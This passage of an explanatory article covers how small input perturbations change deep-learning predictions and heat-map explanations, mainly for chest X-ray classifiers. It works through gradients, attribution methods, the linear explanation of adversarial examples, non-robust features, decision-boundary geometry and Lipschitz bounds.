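# How small input changes alter deep learning predictions and their explanations in high-stakes models

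## What are small input changes, latent features and feature attributions?

Deep learning models are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the function to examples. Hospitals, lenders and carmakers use these models for diagnosis, credit decisions and driving. Such models are called high-stakes because their errors can seriously harm people. A change to the input too small for a person to notice can switch the prediction, often to a wrong answer with high confidence. It can also leave the prediction unchanged but alter the explanation shown with it. Researchers have known of the first weakness since 2013. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) demonstrated the second in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*.

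A chest X-ray classifier illustrates both predictions and explanations. It takes in a radiograph, gives a probability for each of several findings, and shows a doctor a heat map of the regions that influenced those probabilities. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) built two such classifiers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, and one of them serves as the example below.

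### From pixels to confidence

The radiograph is a 320 × 320 grid of grey values, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The model is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image in successive layers. Its last convolutional layer outputs a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. The model averages each of those 1,024 numbers over the grid, then takes weighted sums of the averages to get 14 class scores, one for each finding, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). A class score, also called a logit, can be any number, and a higher score means more evidence for the finding.

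Probabilities come from a last step. Where exactly one class can be right, the usual choice is softmax, which turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of a class can therefore rise merely because the scores of other classes fell. They worked with the raw score for this reason, and most explanation methods do the same.

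A patient can have several findings at once, so the chest X-ray model instead applies a sigmoid to each finding's score s, giving p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). This is the same as softmax over two classes, "present" with score s and "absent" with score 0. A score of 2 gives p ≈ 0.88. The model flags a finding when p passes a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each finding. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches, which here are the inputs where p equals the threshold.

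Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the class it predicts. It can differ from how often the model is right, and sometimes the way the model is trained guarantees that it will. Chapagai and colleagues weighted positive examples up to eight times as heavily as negative ones because most findings are rare. With a weight of eight, a perfectly fitted model would output 0.30 for a group of patients in which about 5% have the finding.

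The last ingredient is the gradient. For every pixel it gives the slope of the class score: how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter while the others stay put. If the slope at one pixel is 0.01, brightening it by 8 grey levels raises the score by roughly 0.08. Writing f(x) for the score, gᵢ for the slope at pixel i and δ for a change to the image,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

A single backward pass through the network computes all 102,400 slopes. The approximation is accurate only near x, because the slopes change as the image changes. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes direction.

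### How small is small?

A perturbation is a change δ made to an input x, so that the model receives x + δ instead of x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed under a chosen measure of size. The maximum-change norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Some researchers instead count the altered pixels.

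With ε = 8 in the maximum-change norm, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. Every pixel can change this much at once, which on a 320 × 320 image gives a Euclidean norm of 2,560. Turning about a hundred pixels from black to white would give the same Euclidean norm but leave a visible speck. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the maximum-change norm because it limits each feature tightly, and they describe their altered photographs at ε = 8 as indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

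However, the norm ignores how the changes are arranged. A sharp-edged square 8 levels brighter than its surroundings may well be visible, while changes of the same size scattered pixel by pixel look like faint grain at most. Radiologists also stretch the contrast of dark regions, which amplifies any perturbation there along with the anatomy. For X-rays, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports wrong diagnoses at ε = 0.021, about 5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It describes the changes as invisible at normal scale and displays them amplified tenfold.

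### Two meanings of "latent feature"

A latent feature is a quantity that a model computes internally to represent the input, unlike a raw pixel, word or measurement. Researchers use the term in two ways.

A classifier's latent features are its activations, the numbers that its layers produce on the way to the scores. The 10 × 10 × 1,024 block in the chest X-ray model is one set of them. No one assigns these numbers a meaning in advance. During training, the model learns whatever quantities help separate the classes, and some may track a clinical sign and others the make of the scanner.

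A generative model builds an image G(z) from a list of coordinates z, called its latent features. Moving one coordinate a little might widen the heart or tilt the ribcage, which changes hundreds of pixels in a coordinated way, many of them by far more than 8 levels. A small change in z can therefore be a large change in pixels. Conversely, adding pixel noise within the budget usually gives an image that a good generative model would not produce.

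### How heat maps assign credit

A doctor who sees "pneumothorax, 0.91" will want to know what in the image produced the number. A heat map can expose a prediction based on the wrong feature. For one incorrect pneumothorax prediction in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), four explanation methods all highlighted the chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat the condition, so a tube can predict the label without being evidence of the disease.

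A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A heat map of these scores over an image is called an attribution map, or saliency map. An attribution's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to make the prediction. Attribution methods define contribution differently, and later results depend on which method the researchers tested.

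The oldest attribution map for deep networks, from Simonyan and colleagues, is the plain gradient, which colours each pixel by |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the size of the score's slope with respect to that pixel. This measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in the pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributed to the score.

Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, comes closer. In a linear model with no constant term, the products add up exactly to the score.

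Both methods fail where the function has flattened. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both methods give x, the only input, no credit for the increase.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual input:

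IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and the flat example correctly gets a credit of 1. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The choice of baseline matters a lot because a pixel that is already black cannot receive any credit against a black baseline. This is a problem for pneumothorax, since air looks dark on an X-ray.

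Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The method distributes the score backwards one layer at a time. In its basic form, a unit k with relevance Rₖ passes Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ to each unit i that feeds it, where a is a unit's activation and w is a connection's weight. The total relevance stays the same at every layer down to the pixels.

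DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), also uses a single backward pass, but it works with differences in activation. It runs the network on both the input x and a reference input x′, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), as with integrated gradients. An input can have a nonzero contribution even where the gradient for that input is zero.

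Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) assigns credit to latent features rather than pixels. For each channel Aₘ of the last convolutional layer (the chest X-ray model has 1,024), it averages the gradient of the score over all positions to get a weight αₘ. The map is max(0, Σₘ αₘAₘ). For the chest X-ray model, this map is 10 × 10, so each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and software enlarges it into the smooth blob the doctor sees. Chapagai and colleagues note that in this network, before the negative values are set to zero, the map sums to a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it is not an independent check on whether that evidence is good.

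Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the features join the input one at a time in random order. The credit of feature i is the average change in the output when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features without i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the result SHAP and proved that it is the only additive attribution with three properties they considered desirable. An exact calculation needs about 2ᵈ evaluations, so every practical version for images is an approximation. They also showed that LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly masked copies of the input,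 belongs to the same additive family.

Completeness does not make an attribution unique. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) splits the credit evenly between x₁ and x₂, while from (1, 0) it gives all the credit to x₂. Both attributions are correct, because they explain changes from different baselines. A heat map can therefore change when someone picks another baseline, even if the model and the X-ray stay the same. Tests of small input changes have to hold such choices fixed.

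### Three outcomes of a small change

With the method fixed, a perturbation can do damage in three ways.

A small input change may alter the prediction by moving a radiograph that the model classified correctly across the decision boundary, as in the X-rays misdiagnosed at ε = 0.021. The doctor can't see the change in the image, but can at least check the prediction against the radiograph and the patient.

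Attribution fragility means that the attribution may change while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues search for the δ that changes the attribution most, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class. Their motivating case is a pathology image that a model correctly classifies as malignant. If an indistinguishable copy gets the same label but a heat map over different tissue, a doctor who uses the map to place a biopsy may put the needle in the wrong spot. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose the new map in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heat map matched that of a cat. Across 100 images for each of six explanation methods, the predicted class never changed and the probabilities barely moved.

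In the third case, probably the hardest to catch, the prediction changes while the attribution looks ordinary. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer", the dog's breed. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located both animals. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, and it may be, but a user who relied on those maps would have had no hint that anything was wrong. The example is an imperfect fit because a deployed system would normally show the map for "airliner".

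The chest X-ray study provides the more worrying evidence, although its errors arose without deliberate perturbation. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest, on a scale where 1 means no concentration. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three test sites for both correct and wrong flags, so a plausible map is weak evidence that a flag is right.

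### Calculated changes and ordinary ones

An adversarial perturbation is calculated to change the output or the explanation as much as possible within a size limit ε. Ordinary variation covers small differences that arise without an attacker, such as sensor noise, a different scanner or rounding. Size alone does not distinguish the two. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by the full ε. The difference between the effect of this random change and that of the adversarial one is due to the choice of direction.

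Even very slight ordinary variation can change a model's decisions. The hospital files in the chest X-ray study stored 10 to 16 bits per pixel, and converting them to 8 bits merges at least four original grey levels into each new one. Even when the images were identical, small differences in floating-point arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18% of decisions (about one in 550) by the study's second model, a vision transformer.

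An input change can also be large in pixel terms and clinically trivial. If the patient stands a few millimetres to the left, pixels along every rib edge change by dozens of grey levels, far outside ε = 8, but a radiologist would still see the same chest. Conversely, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that a small pixel distance does not make a change clinically plausible, because gradient-based attacks can add fine patterns unrelated to anatomy or to how scanners work. The paper instead uses a generative model to look for believable radiographs on which a classifier fails.

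A proof that no perturbation within ε can flip a prediction would also cover every ordinary variation within ε, but not the shifted patient. A successful attack shows that a failure exists within the perturbation budget, but not how often a hospital would encounter it by chance.

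## Why can a tiny change produce a confident wrong prediction?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network that recognises objects well often gives different answers for two images that look the same. Given an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change δ, in the Euclidean norm, that made the network assign x + δ to that class while every pixel stayed in its valid range. An exact search is infeasible for a deep network, so they used an optimisation routine that balances the length of δ against the network's error.

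The search succeeded for every image and every network tested. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a set of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two grey levels.

Random changes reduced accuracy far less than calculated ones. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Calculated changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

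The altered images also fooled networks that were not used to make them. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in a second network with smaller layers, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. Some of the images also fooled networks trained on separate data, so the failures were not just accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images sit in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling rarely finds, but later work has mostly contradicted the idea of isolated pockets.

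### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which already works for a linear model. Let the score be f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, with one weight wᵢ per input. A perturbation changes the score by

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ.

If no input may move by more than ε, each term is at most ε|wᵢ|. It reaches that maximum when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The inputs don't constrain one another, so all the terms can reach their maximum together:

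largest change in score = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

Reversing the sign of every input change lowers the score by the same amount. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε.

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100 × 100 grayscale image, and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Changing every input by ε = 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.0005 per input, or 5 in total. A score of +2.5, which the sigmoid turns into 92% confidence, then becomes −2.5, which is 92% confidence in the opposite answer.

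If the signs of δ are random instead, most of the shifts cancel. The sum of 10,000 random steps of 0.0005 has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, a hundredth of the calculated change. Reaching the decision boundary at a score of zero would take a shift of 2.5, or 50 standard deviations. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe the same gap, a factor proportional to √n, for linear and quadratic classifiers in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, and conclude that testing a system with random noise alone is not enough.

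Cancellation can explain why the original score was only 2.5. If every input is 0.5 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the score is a sum of 10,000 terms of size 0.025, and its typical size is 2.5. If all the terms had the same sign, its size would be 250. The attacker needs only a slight change in each input because the changes all push the score in the same direction, while the terms of the original score mostly offset each other.

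Over a short distance, a deep network is approximately linear, with its gradient acting as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the training loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and changed every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% at ε = 0.1. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

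### Why confidence gives no warning

The network that misclassified 89.4% of the digits had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The sigmoid and softmax functions compute confidence from the scores alone, so a score of −2.5 gives the same confidence whether it comes from an ordinary image or from 10,000 small, coordinated changes.

As ε increases in the example with 10,000 inputs, the model's confidence falls to 50% at ε = 0.005, where the score is zero, and then rises again for the wrong answer. But confidence is below 60% for only about 16% of the way from a score of +2.5 to −2.5, and an attacker can use a larger ε to get past that range. At ε = 0.02, the score is −7.5 and the model is 99.9% confident in the wrong answer, more than it ever was in the right one. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a trained network, where the class scores followed nearly straight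 segments as ε increased and the wrong class kept the highest score over a wide range.

Good calibration doesn't prevent confident wrong predictions. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right in 92% of the cases where it reports 92% confidence. That rate is an average over cases like those used to check it, so an attacker who picks out only the failures can give a calibrated model inputs that it gets wrong every time with 92% confidence.

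Ordinary variation can also worsen calibration. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the overconfidence of modern networks can become more visible on corrupted or perturbed images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists a change in how common each class is as a second source of misleading confidence, alongside adversarial inputs, because the model's probabilities stay biased towards the class frequencies in its training data. This happens even if the images within each class look the same as before. *CalCErt* (2026) derives bounds on the calibration of medical image classifiers under perturbation. On data like the training data, the bounds covered 90% to 99% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 44% for earlier methods, but coverage fell when the data came from a different distribution.

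ReLU networks, a common type built from units that output max(0, t) for an input t, are almost guaranteed to make high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain why in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is exactly linear within each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region. Each class score is then a straight-line function of α, so unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one score's lead over the others grows without limit and the softmax confidence tends to 1.

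Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the rise to arbitrarily high confidence as inputs move away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents it.

The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow forever. However, images of pure noise are far enough from real ones to produce confident wrong predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 noise images to a digit classifier. It gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases.

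Far-away inputs and tiny perturbations are different problems, since an adversarial X-ray is very close to a real one. In both cases, though, the model's score keeps rising in some direction whether or not the model has seen any data there. Radial basis function networks behave differently because their units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple one misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. It was a poor classifier in other respects, and they could not train deeper versions well.

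### Is linearity the cause?

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". The explanation appealed partly because it accounted for why one altered image fools several models. If different networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should share its weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving digits altered to fool a deep network to a plain linear classifier with a softmax output. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for a radial basis function network was 54.3%.

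The strict version of the account is false because the network is not linear all the way from the image to its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear regions between the two images and found that the images lay in different regions. The fast gradient sign direction also crossed significantly more regions than a random direction. The paper concludes that adversarial examples are associated with "unusually non-linear" directions.

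That conclusion about the mechanism may be too strong, because the number of regions a path crosses doesn't show how much the slope changes. The slope can stay nearly the same from one region to the next, and the small effects would still add up. The finding does rule out using the linear formula as an exact description of a deep network. The distance to the boundary and how sharply it bends have to be measured.

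### How close the decision boundary is

For a linear model, the shortest Euclidean distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the size of the score divided by the slope. In the example with 10,000 inputs, ‖w‖₂ is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the boundary is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 away. Deep networks have no such formula.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the distance for networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then the shortest at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Because the search is approximate, the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

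They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes images altered to make the model fail. The table gives their accuracy figures for changes of different Euclidean lengths along the first and tenth directions. A length of 0.5 corresponds to a typical change of about two grey levels per colour value.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
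|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

For the normally trained network, the tenth-best direction is nearly as damaging as the best. The search found all 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. The changes became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction, compared with about the 20th for the adversarially trained network.

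The 50 directions could still be narrow spikes with safe space between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the directions for each subspace and searched for the boundary along each. The boundary was usually close along these combinations too, though sometimes it was much farther away. They counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which for the ordinary network left as few as 40% of the combinations. With that reservation, the result indicates that adversarial images fill large connected regions around ordinary ones, rather than isolated pockets.

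The team also measured curvature at boundary points around 50 of the images, using ten directions per image. The boundary bends where the gradient of the difference between the two class scores changes direction. They counted curvature as positive where the boundary bows towards the image and negative where it bows away. Calculating curvature requires smooth networks, so they trained versions with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU.

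Every boundary point curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. In the ordinarily trained network, the average curvature was more often negative. Curvature was notably larger in the adversarial directions than in random ones. On average, the boundary between a test image and its adversarial copy bent more than the boundary between two test images.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, especially near them. This complicates the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the more robust network had the straighter boundary. The linear formula suggests how both can be true, because the distance to the boundary depends on the score and the slope, and a function can be straight without being steep.

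Adversarial training also spread the classes found near each image more evenly for eight of the ten original classes in a ResNet-50 and for six of ten in a larger architecture. The network's nearest mistakes were therefore less confined to a few similar-looking classes. For deer, the entropy of the nearby classes, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose from 1.41 to 1.98.

How a network was trained affected distance and curvature much more than its architecture or test accuracy did. However, the evidence is limited to small images and to one training run for each CIFAR-10 model. On handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly near black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

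### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that training produces such steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to a person because those directions carry real information about the correct answer.

They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the expected value of y × g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the expected value of y × g(x + δ) stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each input. A useful non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so it helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit it to mislead the model.

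Suppose a faint texture averages +0.01 in images of one class and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the values follow a bell curve, the sign of the texture alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time, so a model that maximises accuracy should give it a large weight. A shift of 0.02 makes one class look like the other. The model's output changes steeply in this direction because of the data, and the linear account describes how an attacker exploits that steepness.

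In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabelled. They chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. An image labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. The new network was right 63.3% of the time on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

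Some visible information could have leaked into this training set, since the perturbation may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh later measured the leak and found it small. A second version of the experiment avoids the problem by giving every image of a class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people can see would answer wrongly on normal images. The network trained this way still reached 43.7% accuracy on normal images. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first version gave 87.9% and the second 64.4%.

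In the reverse test, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and adversarial images. Several groups, some sceptical at first, examined the work in the online journal *Distill*. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that these groups could not refute the empirical argument, and that they replicated and largely extended it.

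Medical images also contain such features. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images with a budget of 4 grey levels. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

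Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other artificial corruptions. On retinal scans, corruption reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 82.90% to 27.72%, while a network trained to rely mainly on robust features fell from 72.60% to 60.90%. The robust network was more accurate on corrupted images in four of the five sets, with pneumonia as the exception. Dependence on non-robust features may therefore matter even in a hospital with no attackers, though the study did not test real differences between scanners or sites. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which ordinary networks do worse than robust ones, and attributes this to misleading non-robust features.

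Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged one limit of this account. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning irregular blind spots of one particular model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account differently, by testing whether non-robust features remain useful when networks learn in other ways than from labelled examples. It argues that they do not, and so are closer to shortcuts of supervised training than to general properties of images. Even if that is right, diagnostic models could still rely on these features, because they usually learn from labels.

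### When are such errors unavoidable?

Some mathematicians have tried to prove that small class-changing perturbations must exist. Their theorems need assumptions about the data or about the network.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the first kind with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points with a positive first coordinate belong to class A and the rest to class B. The squares of a point's n coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/n. The chance that the first coordinate exceeds n^(−1/4) in absolute value is therefore at most 1/√n. With n = 10,000, at least 99% of the points have a first coordinate within 0.1 of the class boundary at zero, so a short step moves them into the other class.

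In this example the correct answer also changes, because the step crosses the true boundary, whereas altering an X-ray doesn't change the patient's condition. A result for two concentric spheres, where the class depends on which sphere a point lies on, is closer to the practical problem. If a model misclassifies a small constant fraction of one sphere, points on that sphere are on average only about 1/√n from an error. Most points are therefore close to an error even when the error rate on random test points is low.

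More general theorems, such as one by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, apply to any classifier, provided the data are not too concentrated in a small part of the input space. It is unclear whether real radiographs meet this condition, because they all show similar anatomy and fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids.

The second kind of theorem allows any fixed input but assumes that the network's weights are random. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved such a result for convolutional networks with two classes in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. With probability at least 0.95, one step along the gradient changes the predicted class. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. In the linear example above, with every input value at 0.5, ‖x‖ is 50 and √d is 100, so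 ‖x‖/√d is 0.5, which equals the distance to the boundary calculated earlier.

The proof is easiest to follow for a continuous path along the gradient. It has three parts, each true with high probability:

1. The score at the input is at most some constant a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

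The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 along the whole path. If the score is positive, moving a distance of 2a/C in the direction that lowers it reduces it by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips. This is the linear argument again, with a proof that the network is close enough to linear for the argument to work.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers widen, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Its biggest restriction is that it assumes random weights, which training changes. But a random network has learned nothing from data, so its sensitivity cannot come from predictive non-robust features. At least before training, high dimension and steep slopes are enough to cause this sensitivity.

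Neither kind of theorem shows that every accurate network must be fragile. Bastounis and colleagues describe a result in which, for some classification problems with well-separated classes, every accurate network of a fixed size is unstable, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. In another result, a stable and an unstable network both classify the data perfectly and can have arbitrarily close weights, so test accuracy would not distinguish them.

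## What role do latent features play?

A classifier computes its class scores from its last set of latent features, so a perturbation can change the prediction only by changing those features. A change too small to see in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

In AlexNet, each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of 363 pixel values, from an 11 × 11 patch in three colours, so small pixel changes can add up as they do in the linear example with 10,000 inputs. Each unit in the second layer then sums 2,400 outputs of the first, many of which have already shifted, so the changes can add up again there and in every later layer.

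A layer's Lipschitz constant limits this growth. It is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖₂ ≤ L‖u − v‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, where φ is the function the layer computes. A layer with L = 1.5 makes a change at most one and a half times as long. If the layer only takes weighted sums, L is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU has L = 1.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the rule for stacking layers. The first layer passes on a change of length at most L₁‖δ‖₂, the second multiplies that by at most L₂, and so on. For K layers, the change in the final features is at most

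L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖δ‖₂.

Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each therefore allow growth of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58-fold. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 2.75 to 11 for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet. Their product allows growth of about 790,000-fold, before counting the network's normalisation layers.

The product is an upper bound that a network will rarely come near. A change would reach it only by pointing in the direction that each layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the horizontal part of a change by 1.5 and the vertical part by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have L = 1.5, so the bound allows growth by a factor of 2.25, but together the layers shrink every change to 0.75 of its length. ReLU units also block any change while their input is negative. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that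 the product bound doesn't account for this blocking, because it assumes only that the activation function has a constant of at most 1.

The product bound can be far larger than the largest measured value. For one small network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 727 and a largest measured value of 19.28. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the two for ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier. For each photograph in a large sample, they measured the largest factor by which the network could amplify a very small change. The product bound exceeded the highest of these factors by about 40 orders of magnitude.

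The sample might have missed steeper places, and calculating the true constant exactly is infeasible. Khromov and Singh therefore took the 1,000 photographs with the highest factors for a smaller network and blended them with one another. The factors rose but did not double. They also tested a toy problem with two inputs, where they could search the whole input space. The training data gave a constant of 136, the full search 144 and the product bound 389. The steepest places lay near the decision boundary, where extra growth does the most harm.

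If the product is small, no small perturbation can change the output much, but harmful perturbations may not exist even if it is large. Standard vision transformers, like the second chest X-ray model described earlier, have no finite bound of this kind because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another.

The length of a latent change is also uninformative by itself, because multiplying all of a layer's features by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would make the change ten times longer but leave every prediction the same. It is better to compare the change with the distance between the latent features of two different images.

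### Matching the latent features of another image

By that yardstick, an invisible change to the pixels can be very large inside the network. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs, a source x and a guide x′. They searched for the perturbation that brought the source's latent features as close as possible to the guide's:

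minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x′)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here φ(x) stands for all the features at one chosen layer. The budget was usually 10 grey levels out of 255, and the researchers could see no trace of the guide in the altered images.

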